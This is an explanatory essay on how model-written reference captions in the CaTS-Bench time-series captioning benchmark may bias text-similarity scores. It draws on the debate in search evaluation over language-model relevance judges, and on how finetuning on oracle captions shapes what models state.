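# Using a strong language model to write a benchmark's reference captions, and testing whether its style biases the scores

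## How a captioning benchmark with model-written references works

Captioning is the task of describing data in ordinary language. The data may be a photograph, a video, a speech recording or a time series (measurements in order of time, such as a shop's weekly sales). Researchers compare models at this task using a captioning benchmark, which has a fixed set of inputs and a reference caption, treated as correct, for each input. Every model under evaluation captions the same inputs, and a program scores its captions by how closely they resemble the references. "Candidate" can mean either the model or a caption it produces.

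Reference captions are slow and expensive for people to write, so some benchmark builders use a strong language model, called the oracle, to write them. A candidate model's caption may then be close to the oracle's because it describes the data well, or just because the two models write in a similar style. Anyone who uses such a benchmark would want to know how much of a score comes from similar style.

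CaTS-Bench, a benchmark for time series captions, is a good case to study because its makers changed the references between versions. *CaTS-Bench* (Zhou, Yashwante and colleagues, 2025) scored models mostly against captions written by Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Ten months later, the same team published a version (Zhou, Yashwante and colleagues, 2026) that uses captions rewritten by people as its standard.

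### Why one series has many good captions

One of the published samples covers Djibouti's yearly carbon dioxide emissions from 2010 to 2018. In millions of metric tons, emissions fell from 0.52 in 2010 to 0.32 in 2011 and 0.30 in 2012. They were 0.38, 0.41 and 0.51 in the next three years, and 0.43, 0.41 and 0.47 in the last three. The reference caption gives the average (0.42), the standard deviation (0.07), the starting value, the low of 0.30 in 2012 and the final value. Apart from the final value, it describes the years after 2012 only as having some increases and decreases.

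Another careful writer might have started with the first year, when emissions fell by nearly 40%. A third might have noted that emissions were almost back to their starting level by 2015. Both statements are true, but the reference includes neither. Two writers who picked the same facts would still order and phrase them differently. Descriptions of a street photograph vary too, because one person mentions the cyclist and another the weather.

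Zhou and colleagues justified using an oracle partly by arguing that captioning is subjective, so a single ground truth is ill-defined, and that a model can at least supply references at scale. This is reasonable up to a point, because if no caption is the one right answer, a human's caption isn't either. But the scoring program still compares each candidate with one particular text, and the less canonical that text is, the more its author's habits affect the score.

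### From a raw series to a score

The pipeline starts from 11 public datasets of real measurements. They include hourly air pollution readings from 453 Indian cities, monthly traffic at United States border crossings, crime reports from Los Angeles, COVID-19 cases by country and weekly sales at 45 Walmart stores. Many of these series are too long to caption whole, so a program cuts out a window at random. For most of the datasets, a window has 5 to 150 values, with a lower maximum where the original series is short.

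One window from the border data holds nine monthly counts of trucks entering Montana at the port of Del Bonita: 57, 75, 100, 93, 48, 71, 38, 40 and 51. The program attaches a metadata record that lists the port, the border, the means of transport and the dates. The record also gives the window's mean (63.67), minimum, maximum and standard deviation, and the same statistics for the port's whole history, where the mean is 70.79. The program then draws the window as a line plot with a random colour and line width.

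Zhou and colleagues made about 20,000 of these bundles. To keep test data out of the training data, they split every series by time, taking training windows from the first 80% and test windows from the last 20%.

The oracle, Gemini 2.0 Flash, then writes the reference captions. It receives the numbers, the full metadata record and, according to the published version, the plot. The first version lists no plot among the inputs. The model is prompted to write one paragraph of at most four sentences that describes trends, gives concrete numbers and dates, compares the data with what is normal, and uses only the data supplied. The team also checked a large sample of the captions by hand against the data.

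The candidates have a harder task than the oracle. They are given the series, the plot and the background metadata, including the historical statistics, but not the window's own mean, extremes or standard deviation. As the oracle, Gemini can copy 63.67 from its prompt. The candidates, which also include Gemini, have to calculate it from the nine counts.

The two prompts are otherwise similar. Both use the same lines to ask for engaging, natural-sounding text and to discourage repetitive phrasing. The candidates may write four to five sentences, and the oracle may write four. Some of the similarity between a candidate's caption and the oracle's must therefore come from the instructions, regardless of any similarity between the models.

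In the last step, a program scores each candidate's caption by comparing it with the reference, averages the scores within each domain, and then averages the domain scores so that large domains do not outweigh small ones.

### What changed between the two versions

In the first version, the main test set had about 4,000 captions written by Gemini. Zhou and colleagues called them semi-synthetic, but "synthetic references" is a simpler name for reference captions that a model wrote and nobody rewrote. A smaller set had 579 "human-revisited" captions from four domains, although the counts for those domains add up to only 549.

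The published version reverses the priority and uses as its standard 1,746 human-rewritten references, which people produced by editing drafts from four language models. Zhou and colleagues say they did this to reduce possible oracle bias and sameness of style. The set covers 10 of the 11 domains, leaving out air quality, which has 886 synthetic test captions.

The team kept Gemini's captions and now uses about 16,000 of them to finetune models, or train them further, on this task. Another 1,746 cover exactly the same windows as the human-rewritten set, so one can score the same candidate caption against each kind of reference.

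### The metrics that compare two texts

CaTS-Bench reports nine scores for each model in its main results. Five of them measure how similar two texts are, and three of those five are overlap metrics, which are based on shared words or word sequences.

BLEU looks at sequences of n words, usually for n from one to four. Write pₙ for the share of the candidate's n-word sequences that also occur in the reference, where a repeated sequence counts only as often as the reference contains it. Then

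BLEU = BP × exp(Σ wₙ log pₙ).

The weights wₙ are usually equal and sum to one, which makes the exponential the geometric mean of the shares. BP is a brevity penalty that stops a model from scoring well by writing only a few words that are likely to be in the reference. It equals 1 if the candidate is longer than the reference and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise, where c and r are the lengths of the candidate and the reference in words.

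ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest list of words that appears in both captions in the same order, with gaps allowed. In its balanced form,

ROUGE-L = 2 × LCS / (r + c).

METEOR matches single words more loosely, accepting shared stems, synonyms and paraphrases as well as exact matches. It computes F = 10PR / (R + 9P), where precision (P) is the share of candidate words that are matched and recall (R) is the share of reference words that are matched. This formula weights recall nine times as heavily as precision. METEOR then multiplies F by 1 − 0.5 × (chunks/matches)³, where a chunk is an unbroken run of matched words, so a caption with the right words in scattered order loses up to half its score.

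The other two are embedding metrics. A neural network turns text into vectors, lists of numbers that lie close together when the network treats the texts as similar, and the metric measures similarity as the cosine of the angle between vectors. DeBERTa score compares individual tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It finds the most similar reference token for each token in the candidate and averages those similarities to get a precision P. Doing the same for each token in the reference gives a recall R, and the score is 2PR / (P + R). SimCSE uses one vector for each whole caption and reports the cosine between the two. Zhou and colleagues include these metrics to capture agreement in meaning independent of exact phrasing, but how independent they are has to be tested.

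### The two numeric metrics

A caption can share nearly all its words with the reference and still get the numbers wrong. CaTS-Bench therefore adds two metrics of its own. Both count a number as correct if it is within 5% of the right value, but they check against different things.

The numeric fidelity score checks against the reference caption. A program extracts every number in the reference except dates and looks for matches in the candidate. Recall R is the proportion of the reference's numbers that the candidate captures, and accuracy A is the precision of the numbers that match. The score is a weighted harmonic combination of the two, with a weight of 0.3 on accuracy and 0.7 on recall. In the usual form of a weighted harmonic mean this is

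score = 1 / (0.3/A + 0.7/R).

The score is 0.59 when A = 1 and R = 0.5, and 0.77 when the values are swapped. By design, omissions lower the score more than imprecision does. Zhou and colleagues argue that leaving out a critical figure often harms a decision more than a small rounding difference does. But a figure counts as "critical" here if whoever wrote the reference chose to mention it.

Statistical inference accuracy is a data-based metric, meaning that it checks a caption's claims against the series itself and doesn't use the reference. A language model extracts any claims about the window's mean, minimum, maximum or standard deviation from the candidate's caption, and a program compares each claim with the true value. Statistics that a caption omits don't affect the score. A model that stated the mean only once in the whole test, correctly, would have a perfect success rate for means,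 so the team also reports how often models attempt each statistic.

Gemini 2.0 Flash also picks out the claims. Zhou and colleagues repeated this step with GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku, and the resulting rankings of the candidates had correlations of 0.75 to 0.99 with Gemini's. Agreement was weakest on standard deviations.

GPT-4o's results show how the two kinds of check differ. Scoring its captions against synthetic references instead of human-rewritten ones raised BLEU from 0.090 to 0.128 and numeric fidelity from 0.739 to 0.772. Its accuracy stayed at 0.921 for means, 0.998 for maxima and 0.995 for minima.

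### Two true captions with very different scores

A small invented case makes the dependence on wording concrete. Suppose a museum counts its visitors from Monday to Thursday and gets 20, 30, 50 and 40. The reference caption is:

> Visitors rose from 20 on Monday to a peak of 50 on Wednesday, then fell to 40.

One candidate stays near that wording:

> Visitors climbed from 20 on Monday to a high of 50 on Wednesday, then dropped to 40.

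Another gives the same facts in a different order:

> Attendance peaked on Wednesday at 50, up from 20 on Monday, and ended the period at 40.

All three captions are 17 words long, so r + c is 34 in both comparisons. The caption with "climbed" differs from the reference in three words and keeps the other 14 in order, so its ROUGE-L is 28/34, or 0.82. The caption with "attendance" shares eight words with the reference, but at most five of them appear in the same order ("from 20 on Monday … 40"), so its ROUGE-L is 10/34, or 0.29.

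A false caption copies the reference except that it puts Wednesday's peak at 90. Sixteen words match in order, so its ROUGE-L is 32/34.

| Candidate caption | True? | ROUGE-L | BLEU | Reference numbers matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Visitors climbed …" | yes | 0.82 | 0.54 | 3 of 3 |
| "Attendance peaked …" | yes | 0.29 | 0.18 | 3 of 3 |
| Copy of the reference with 90 for 50 | no | 0.94 | 0.83 | 2 of 3 |

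The false caption scores highest on both overlap metrics. Numeric fidelity penalizes the error and gives the two true captions the same score, as it should. But it misses the caption "Attendance averaged 35 a day", which is also true of this series, because 35 matches none of the reference's three numbers. Only the data-based check, which compares 35 with the actual mean, scores that caption as correct.

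METEOR and the embedding metrics would probably show a smaller gap between the true captions than this example suggests, since "climbed" and "rose", or "attendance" and "visitors", are close in meaning. Real captions are also several sentences long and overlap far less than these do. Against the human-rewritten references, the 20 systems in the main results have BLEU scores between 0.029 and 0.131 and ROUGE-L scores between 0.195 and 0.325. These ranges are so narrow that a difference of a few thousandths can change a system's rank.

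### Which models the scores describe

The 20 systems include GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and smaller open models such as Llama 3.2 Vision, LLaVA v1.6 and Idefics 2. As of December 2026, most of them are several generations old. The newest general-purpose models that Zhou and colleagues tried, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, appear only in an additional comparison, and newer models have surpassed those too. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how well the best current models caption a time series, but they are still useful for studying how the scoring behaves.

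GPT-5.1 scored below GPT-4o on all five text metrics when compared with the human-rewritten references, with a BLEU of 0.058 versus 0.090. It scored higher on numeric fidelity, 0.820 versus 0.739, and was slightly more accurate on means, maxima and minima. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the newest proprietary models do not consistently outperform their predecessors. But GPT-5.1 may describe the series at least as accurately, in words that are further from the references, since a lower text-metric score can result from either a worse description or different wording. GPT-4o was one of the four models whose drafts people edited into those references.

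### References in other captioning benchmarks

Benchmarks outside time series also use model-written references. For StyleInstructCaps, a benchmark for describing how a person speaks, Chandra, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark for Controllable Speaking-Style Captioning in Audio-Language Models*, had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write the evaluation captions from records of each speaker's accent, emotion and similar traits. They had a different model, Mistral-Small-24B-Instruct, write the training captions, so that no tested model would gain an advantage from training on text by the writer of the evaluation captions. Most of their scores do not depend on resemblance to the captions, because language models judge each candidate caption against the underlying records. A benchmark with model-written references can therefore be much less exposed to their style than one that scores with BLEU.

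Other benchmarks still rely on human annotators. For OmniDCBench, a set of 1,122 videos with descriptions averaging 995 words, *TimeChat-Captioner* (Yao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) had people write all the references and used Gemini-2.5-Pro only for training captions. CaTS-Bench has moved towards the same split between human references and model-written training captions, though its human editors start from model drafts. *CapRiCorn-1K* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) also used human annotators, who listed the key points of 1,000 videos of up to ten minutes each. The paper justifies the expense on the grounds that automatic annotation can be no broader or more accurate than the model that does it.

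## What it means to treat a model as an oracle

Calling a model an oracle implies that it has information the candidates have to infer, that what it writes is true, and that the facts it mentions are the right standard for judging other captions.

The truck counts from Del Bonita show how these claims differ. Gemini 2.0 Flash receives the mean, 63.67, in its prompt, so it has the information. If it writes that the port averaged 63.67 trucks a month, the statement is accurate. But a good caption of those nine months might leave out the mean and mention the fall from 93 trucks in August to 48 in September, and you can't tell which caption is better from the model's information or accuracy. Most of the evidence for CaTS-Bench's oracle concerns information and accuracy, but the text metrics depend on its authority.

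### The prompts ask for different content

Only the oracle's prompt includes the window's own statistics, and the two prompts also ask for different content. Zhou and colleagues tell the oracle to focus on trends and patterns, highlight significant spikes and dips, and use the statistics to judge how normal the window is. The oracle must call each difference minor, moderate or significant, but doesn't have to quote the historical figures.

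The candidates get a list of seven instructions, which include giving numerical values for the maximum, minimum, mean and standard deviation, and describing the phases of the timeline in order. The prompt adds that some items may not be needed.

Gemini's captions suggest that this difference matters. As the oracle, Gemini used a term for spread, such as "standard deviation" or "variance", in 1,376 of its 4,005 test captions, or about a third. As a candidate, it stated a standard deviation for at least 94% of the windows in each of the eight domains with published attempt rates. So the same model includes different facts under different instructions, and some of the oracle's apparent judgement about what matters comes from the people who wrote its prompt. A candidate that follows its own prompt closely will often include a statistic that the reference leaves out.

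### The case for the practice

The case for treating a model as an oracle starts from the premise that no single caption is canonical. In the first version of the benchmark, Zhou and colleagues inferred from this that captions from a model tied closely to the data could serve as a "practical proxy" for evaluation. The premise is true, but it is an equally good reason not to score captions by their distance from any single text.

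Another premise, also true, is that human captions are costly and have a style of their own. Two of the paper's authors edited the human-rewritten set, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that human writers bring stylistic biases too. But the editors aren't being scored, so their style probably lowers most models' scores by similar amounts, whereas Gemini's style could raise the scores of Gemini and any model that writes like it.

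The best-supported premise is that a model rarely errs when it is given precomputed statistics. To check this, the team searched the synthetic test captions for keywords such as "average", "peak" and "increasing", and compared each claim by hand with the series and its metadata. Of 2,879 claims, 98.6% were correct, including all 123 statements of a window's standard deviation. Accuracy was lowest, at 97.0%, for the 45 claims that a series was stable.

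The paper's main text describes this result as 98.6% of about 2,900 captions being correct, but the itemized counts are of claims, not captions. A caption usually makes several claims, so the share of captions with an error is higher than 1.4%. If each caption makes four claims and errors are independent, about 5.5% of captions contain at least one error, which is still low for a reference set.

The check has categories for statistics, trends and comparisons with historical figures or norms, but not for percentage changes. One published sample caption gives the rise in India's agricultural productivity index from its initial value as 35%, but the rise from 83.65 to 109.67 is 31%. (It is 35% if measured from the next year's low.) Another reference caption, about COVID-19 in Luxembourg, adds that case numbers are "known to fluctuate unpredictably". Nobody could verify that from the eleven days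 of data, and the oracle's prompt rules out such additions.

Zhou and colleagues also tested how much the metadata contributes. They generated captions with and without it and checked 50 of each by hand for wrong statistics, wrong timing and invented values. Of the captions generated with metadata, 49 were correct, compared with only 5 of those generated without it. The samples are small, but the gap is too wide to be chance. The oracle's accuracy therefore comes mostly from the program that computed the statistics, and much less from the model's skill at reading a series.

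The figure of 5 in 50 seems low given how well Gemini does as a candidate. Without the window's statistics, it gets 89% of its stated means right and about 99% of its maxima and minima. One likely reason is that a single wrong statement makes a whole caption incorrect, and Gemini is bad at standard deviations, with no more than 52% right in any of the eight domains. Another is that candidates are given the historical statistics, while a model that has to compare a series with normal levels without any metadata tends to make something up.

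Together, the premises show that the oracle's captions are usually acceptable. They don't support the stronger assumption behind the scoring, that a caption closer to the oracle's is a better caption.

### Omissions, and an oracle that competes

A caption can be right in every claim and still leave out the most important thing about a series. The manual check can't detect this, because it covers only what the caption contains. Zhou and colleagues' keyword counts partly address the problem. Every synthetic caption includes at least one statistic or trend, and 3,930 of the 4,005 mention an average of some kind. A defender could add that human references omit things too, since nobody can fit everything into four sentences.

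The counts show that the captions are never empty, but they don't measure whether the content suits the series. Mentioning an average 98% of the time looks more like a habit than a judgement about each series. For a series that is flat apart from one enormous spike, the average is among the less useful facts. A proper test of omissions would need readers who want the data for some purpose and can say what the captions left out.

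Another objection is that Gemini 2.0 Flash writes the references and is then one of the models scored against them. The defence is that Gemini as a candidate isn't given the statistics it had as the oracle, so it can't simply reproduce its earlier captions. Its captions reach a BLEU of only 0.173 against its own references. Zhou and colleagues also describe the single oracle as a "proof of concept" and say that others could replace it.

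Withholding the statistics makes it harder for Gemini to match the numbers in its own reference captions, but Gemini can still benefit from having written them in its usual phrasing and order. Measuring that advantage requires changing the references.

A further objection would apply even if the oracle never competed. A candidate that describes a series better than the oracle must differ from it, and it loses points for differing. On this view, the benchmark cannot measure quality above the oracle's own. Researchers who study search engines have argued about this problem at length.

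### The ceiling argument in information retrieval

The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run every year since 1991, compares search systems using relevance judgments. These record which documents are relevant to each search request. Six contractors take two to four weeks to make them for a typical TREC task, so it is tempting to use a language model instead.

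*Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (Soboroff, 2024) argues that it is a mistake to score search systems against a language model's relevance judgments. Soboroff's reason is that judging whether a document is relevant is the same task as retrieving relevant documents, since both predict relevance. The model's judgments are therefore the output of one more search system, and scoring other systems against them measures how similar those systems are to the model.

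Let R be the set of documents that the answer key marks as relevant, and let E be a score that is highest when a system ranks everything in R above everything else. A ranking copied from the key gets the maximum score. Now suppose that documents A, B and C are all relevant but the judge missed C. A system that returns A and C as its top two results gets credit only for A, because the key treats C as irrelevant, while a system that copies the judge and returns A and B gets full credit.

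Soboroff concludes that a new and better model will score lower than the old one, because the documents that only it finds count as errors. He had seen a related effect much earlier, in a 2001 experiment with two colleagues. They replaced TREC's human judgments with a random selection from the documents that the competing systems had retrieved, and the best systems then looked like the worst. Other researchers later explained why. In one year's data, an average of 11 systems had found each relevant document and only 3 had found each irrelevant one, so a random selection rewarded systems for finding what everyone else found. The best systems got no credit for the relevant documents that the others missed.

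The ceiling argument is logically sound, but it does not establish the prediction about new models. A new model could correct ten of the old model's mistakes, depart from the key in two places where the key is wrong, and still score higher than the old model. A better model is certain to score lower than another system only if that system already matches the key perfectly. Soboroff concedes that human answer keys impose the same ceiling. He regards "super-human" scores on such benchmarks as measurement error, and prefers human keys because human performance is the ideal that search systems aim for.

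Evidence on the other side came from a TREC task. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues, 2024), which Soboroff co-authored, compared human judgments with those of Umbrela, a tool that prompts a language model for relevance grades. The two sets of judgments ranked the competing systems in nearly the same order, with a Kendall's τ of 0.89. (Kendall's τ is the share of pairs of systems that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders.) The team concluded that Umbrela's judgments could replace human ones for measuring how well whole systems perform.

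Clarke and Dietz (2024) disagreed in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*. They pointed out that weak systems are easy to tell apart and raise the correlation. Among the top 20 systems, τ was only 0.51, so the two rankings ordered about a quarter of the pairs of systems differently. Clarke's team had also entered a system designed to exploit such a judge. It pooled the top documents from 15 preliminary searches, had GPT-4o grade them, and ranked them by those grades and by further pairwise comparisons. The system ranked 5th by Umbrela's judgments and 28th by the human assessors'.

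Clarke and Dietz then simulated what would happen if every competitor used the judge. They re-ordered each system's results using Umbrela's grades, then scored the new results with both Umbrela's grades and the human judgments. The re-ordering improved the systems according to the human judgments, so Umbrela is a good search component. But twelve systems now scored above 0.95 out of 1 on Umbrela's grades, and between 0.68 and 0.72 on the human judgments. Among the top five systems, τ was −0.40, so the two scoring methods ranked seven of the ten pairs in opposite order.

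The inflated scores are the most convincing evidence here. The low correlations are harder to interpret, because people had judged only 27 of the queries and closely matched systems easily swap ranks. A second team of human assessors would probably reorder them too, but Clarke and Dietz don't report how much. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) treats as an open question whether model judges can detect small but meaningful differences between strong systems.

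Later results have not settled the dispute. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (2026) reports that the best automatic judgments agreed with human ones in only 30% to 34% of cases. But disagreements about single documents can average out. *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026) summarizes work on Brazilian Portuguese collections and reports that model and human judgments ranked systems similarly on three measures, though not on precision or recall over the top ten results.

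*Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (2026) tested the idea that judging and retrieving are the same task by using re-rankers, programs that re-order search results, as judges. The re-rankers did better than Umbrela in about 40% to 50% of cases, as one would expect if the tasks are the same. They also rated their own rankings highest, followed by those of re-rankers from the same family. Model judgments seem good enough to separate strong systems from weak ones, but risky for picking the best of the strong systems or for scoring a system related to the judge.

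### How far the argument carries over to captions

As an exception, Soboroff allows a model to write the answer key if it has more knowledge about relevance than the systems under test, for example because it was trained on human judgments for the same requests. Gemini, the oracle in CaTS-Bench, has more information than the candidates, but the extra information is four statistics of the window, which a candidate can calculate. One system in the benchmark, QwenVL PAL, writes a Python program to produce its caption and gets 98.5% of its means right. In captioning, the equivalent of knowledge about relevance would be knowledge of what a reader needs to hear, which the metadata record doesn't contain. The exception therefore supports relying on Gemini for accurate statistics, but gives no further reason to treat it as an authority on what a caption should say.

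In TREC, the assessor is often the person who thought up the search request, so that person's needs decide what counts as relevant. Captioning benchmarks generally have no one in that position. In CaTS-Bench, for example, no one requested the description of truck traffic at Del Bonita. The human editors can correct a caption and improve its prose, but they have no special authority to decide which facts belong in it.

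The argument applies more strongly to captions than to search results in one respect. A search system loses credit unfairly only where the answer key is wrong, such as when it omits document C, whereas a caption can lose points even against a flawless reference because it uses different but equally good facts or words.

The highest BLEU against the human-rewritten references is 0.131 out of a possible 1, so every candidate has plenty of room to score higher. If the references put better models at a disadvantage, it is because each difference from them lowers the score, at every level of quality.

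### GPT-5.1 against the human-rewritten references

The published results allow a rough test of this argument. Zhou and colleagues scored GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, both newer than the oracle, against the human-rewritten references. Human references also impose a ceiling, so if the argument is right, better models should score worse on resemblance to the references and better on checks against the data.

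| Measure | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.113 | 0.083 | 0.058 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.283 | 0.259 | 0.227 |
| METEOR | 0.304 | 0.287 | 0.298 |
| DeBERTa score | 0.694 | 0.690 | 0.657 |
| SimCSE | 0.884 | 0.885 | 0.875 |
| Numeric fidelity | 0.757 | 0.783 | 0.820 |
| Stated means correct | 0.894 | 0.967 | 0.926 |
| Stated maxima correct | 0.991 | 0.995 | 1.000 |
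| Stated minima correct | 0.985 | 0.992 | 0.999 |

The scores are consistent with this. GPT-5.1 has about half the BLEU of Gemini 2.0 Flash and a clearly lower ROUGE-L, but it does better on numeric fidelity and on all three statistics. Gemini 3 Flash shows a milder version of the same split, and its embedding scores are almost identical to its predecessor's. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the newest models do not consistently outperform older ones, which is a fair summary of the table only if every row measures quality.

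The ceiling is one possible explanation, but caption length could also account for much of the pattern. ROUGE-L divides the number of words two captions share in order by their combined length. If Gemini 2.0 Flash's captions are as long as the references, and GPT-5.1's share just as many words with the references in order, GPT-5.1's captions would have to be about 50% longer to lower the score from 0.283 to 0.227. The five-sentence limit doesn't rule that out, because sentences can be long.

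The METEOR scores support the same explanation. METEOR mostly rewards coverage of the reference, and GPT-5.1 nearly catches up on it, with 0.298 against 0.304. GPT-5.1 does worst on BLEU, which penalizes every extra phrase. Captions that cover about as much of the reference and then add more would produce this pattern, but the published results for these models do not include caption lengths, so the explanation remains a guess.

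Longer captions would also weaken the evidence in GPT-5.1's favour. Numeric fidelity rewards a caption for containing the reference's numbers and doesn't penalise extra ones, so a caption crammed with figures can score well even if it reads badly. Accuracy on means, maxima and minima is safer evidence because it doesn't use the reference. The newer models do improve on it, though only slightly for maxima and minima, where Gemini 2.0 Flash was already close to 100%. These gains suggest that the newer models are at least as accurate, but they can't show that the captions are better descriptions.

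How well the prompt suits each model may also affect the scores. Every candidate got the same template, and the team avoided tuning it to particular models. A model that follows instructions more literally might work through all seven items, state all four statistics and describe each phase of the series. Humans wrote the references by revising drafts from the same pipeline that produced the oracle's captions, so GPT-5.1's captions could overlap less with the references because it did what its prompt requested. Gemini 2.0 Flash may also have an advantage because it wrote some of those drafts.

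It is also possible that GPT-5.1's captions are worse to read, with numbers that are accurate but poorly chosen. To separate these explanations, one could give all the models the oracle's instructions without its statistics, set the same word count for each, and have readers who can see the series choose between the captions without knowing which model wrote each one. If readers preferred GPT-5.1's captions but they still scored lowest on BLEU, captioning would be a clear example in support of the ceiling argument.

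## Wording, choice of content and errors: what references pass on

GPT-5.1's captions may differ from the references in phrasing, in which facts they mention, or because one of the two texts is wrong. When an oracle writes the references, its wording, content selection (which facts it mentions) and factual errors all become part of the standard, and each affects the scores differently.

The example captions that Zhou and colleagues published include a habit of wording, a choice of content and an error. The habit of wording appears in the references for farm productivity in Malawi, farm output in Bulgaria and COVID-19 cases in Luxembourg, which all compare the series with a historical mean and then add "suggesting a period of". A candidate could make the same point without any of those words by writing "so productivity was unusually high".

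The reference for Papua New Guinea's death rate is an example of content selection, since two of its three sentences compare the country with the global average. A candidate that describes only Papua New Guinea leaves out most of what the reference covers, even if it describes the country's figures perfectly.

The error is in the caption about India's productivity index, which gives a rise of 35% instead of 31%. That caption contains seven numbers apart from dates. A candidate that gives the correct percentage and matches the other six numbers exactly scores 0.90 on numeric fidelity, because 31 is more than 5% away from 35. A candidate that also matches those six but repeats the error scores 1.

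The definitions of the metrics imply roughly the following effects. The entries for the embedding metrics are the least certain.

| Metric | Effect of the oracle's wording | Effect of its content selection | Effect of its errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU, ROUGE-L | strong | strong | slight, since a wrong number is one word among many |
| METEOR | weaker, since synonyms count | strong | slight |
| DeBERTa score, SimCSE | probably weaker | strong | probably slight |
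| Numeric fidelity | almost none | strong, through the choice of numbers | direct: repeating a wrong number earns credit |
| Statistical inference accuracy | almost none | none | none |

Numeric fidelity is the entry most likely to mislead, because it ignores phrasing and so looks like a neutral check on accuracy.

### How a candidate comes to resemble the oracle

References influence other models most directly through training. Zhou and colleagues finetuned six open models on Gemini's captions, from which the models could learn both its phrases and its choice of facts. After finetuning, LLaVA's caption for Malawi includes "suggesting a period of relatively stronger productivity growth". The untuned model's caption has a similar clause, "suggesting a need for economic development", but not Gemini's stock phrase "a period of". The influence is less visible when a developer uses another model's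 output as general training data. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) warn in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* that a model can inherit many of another model's habits this way.

Models from the same family can also resemble each other because they share training data and methods. Sun and colleagues tested this by training a classifier to identify which model wrote a text. It was right 96.3% of the time with four models from different developers, but only 59.8% of the time with four sizes of Qwen2.5. Guessing would be right 25% of the time in both cases, so models from the same family are much harder to tell apart but don't write identically. This is a reason to look closely at Gemini 3 Flash and Google's open Gemma models in CaTS-Bench, as well as Gemini 2.0 Flash.

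Finally, two models may write alike even if neither learned from the other and they have no common parent, for instance because developers train on much of the same web text. In the same experiments, the two models from different families that were hardest to tell apart were the base versions of Llama and Qwen, before any training to follow instructions. The classifier told them apart only 81.7% of the time, compared with at least 95.7% for every other pair of base models.

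A benchmark's builders can list finetuned models separately and can usually tell a model's family from its name. Coincidental resemblance is harder to handle because a model's documentation doesn't show it.

### Copying the oracle's choice of facts

Idefics 2, an open model with 8 billion parameters, changed what it mentioned in its captions after finetuning. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o label the kinds of information in about 1,300 of these captions, and spot-checked the labels by hand. The share of captions with a comparison rose from 6.5% to 95.6%, and the share with an average or similar measure rose from 14.0% to 95.5%. Mentions of variability rose from 31.6% to 88.1%. Mentions of minima changed least, rising from 51.7% to 64.1%.

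The figure for averages is now close to Gemini's 98%, as one would expect if the model had copied Gemini's choice of content. But the candidates' prompt also includes instructions to give a mean and a comparison with historical or global norms, and Idefics 2 rarely followed either instruction before finetuning. Some of the change may therefore have come from learning to do the task, which the model might also have learned from another writer's captions.

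The labels record whether a caption contains a comparison, not whether the comparison is true. In the finetuned Idefics 2 caption for Papua New Guinea, the global death rate falls from 7.57 to 7.16 per thousand between 2017 and 2021. In the reference, it rises from 7.53 to 8.57. A rise is far more plausible because the period includes the first two years of the pandemic. The untuned model's caption contains no global comparison.

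Zhou and colleagues present this caption as a success because its mean of 6.49 is very close to the true 6.52. That is fair for the mean, but the caption has the same kind of content as the reference and reverses the direction of the global trend. The benchmark's data-based metric doesn't check claims about the rest of the world.

### The Malawi caption

Zhou and colleagues' example of failure is a LLaVA v1.6 caption for Malawi's productivity index from 2008 to 2017. The untuned model gives no mean, while the finetuned model gives 99.88 when the true value is 98.93.

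This value is off by only about 1%, so the benchmark's metric, which has a 5% tolerance, would count it as correct. The historical mean is a much bigger problem. The finetuned caption gives it as 94.84 instead of the reference's 61.88, and so describes the period as only moderately above Malawi's usual productivity rather than far above it.

Numeric fidelity doesn't distinguish the two LLaVA captions, which both score about 0.88. The reference contains six numbers besides dates: 85.99, 110.47, 100.0, 107.82, 98.93 and 61.88. Under the published rule, both captions match all of them except 61.88. The untuned caption never states a mean, but it mentions the value 100, which counts as a match for 98.93 because it is within 5%. The accuracy check on stated statistics excludes historical figures, so it would not detect the 94.84 either.

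Zhou and colleagues trace the invented statistics to the training loss. In finetuning, a model reads a reference caption one token at a time and predicts the next token. Its loss is

L = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, input),

where xₜ is the token that the reference actually contains at position t. The loss is small when the model gave that token a high probability.

Suppose nearly every reference contains a phrase such as "with a mean of". Giving this phrase a probability of 0.98 where it occurs adds 0.02 to a model's loss, while giving it 0.10 adds 2.3. The model therefore learns to start the phrase whether or not it can determine the number that follows. When it can't, it minimizes its loss by spreading probability over plausible values. The loss treats digits like any other tokens and has no separate penalty for false statements. When the finetuned model writes a caption, it starts the phrase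 and then has to supply some number.

Zhou and colleagues put this slightly differently, saying that a wrong guess is penalized less than leaving the statistic out. Strictly, the model never leaves anything out during this kind of training, because it always continues from the reference's text. The conclusion is the same, though. The mechanism is convincing, but they didn't test it, for example by removing the means from the training captions and checking whether the finetuned model stopped stating them.

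### The case that finetuned captions are better

The opposing reading is that finetuning improves the captions, and Zhou and colleagues describe the finetuned Idefics 2 captions as more complete and informative. The Malawi example partly supports them. The untuned LLaVA caption is less detailed, but it still places the peak of 110.47 in 2014 instead of 2017. It also describes productivity as seemingly low by global or regional standards without giving a figure. The finetuned caption gives the 2017 value correctly.

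Finetuning raised the accuracy of Idefics 2's stated means from 46.0% to 85.9%. If every mention of an average counts as a stated mean, 100 untuned captions contain about 6 correct means and 8 wrong ones, while 100 finetuned captions contain about 82 correct and 13 wrong. This estimate is rough because the two sets of figures come from different samples and some averages are historical. Still, correct statements increased much more than false ones. Most readers would probably accept that trade, but a reader who needs to rely on each number might not.

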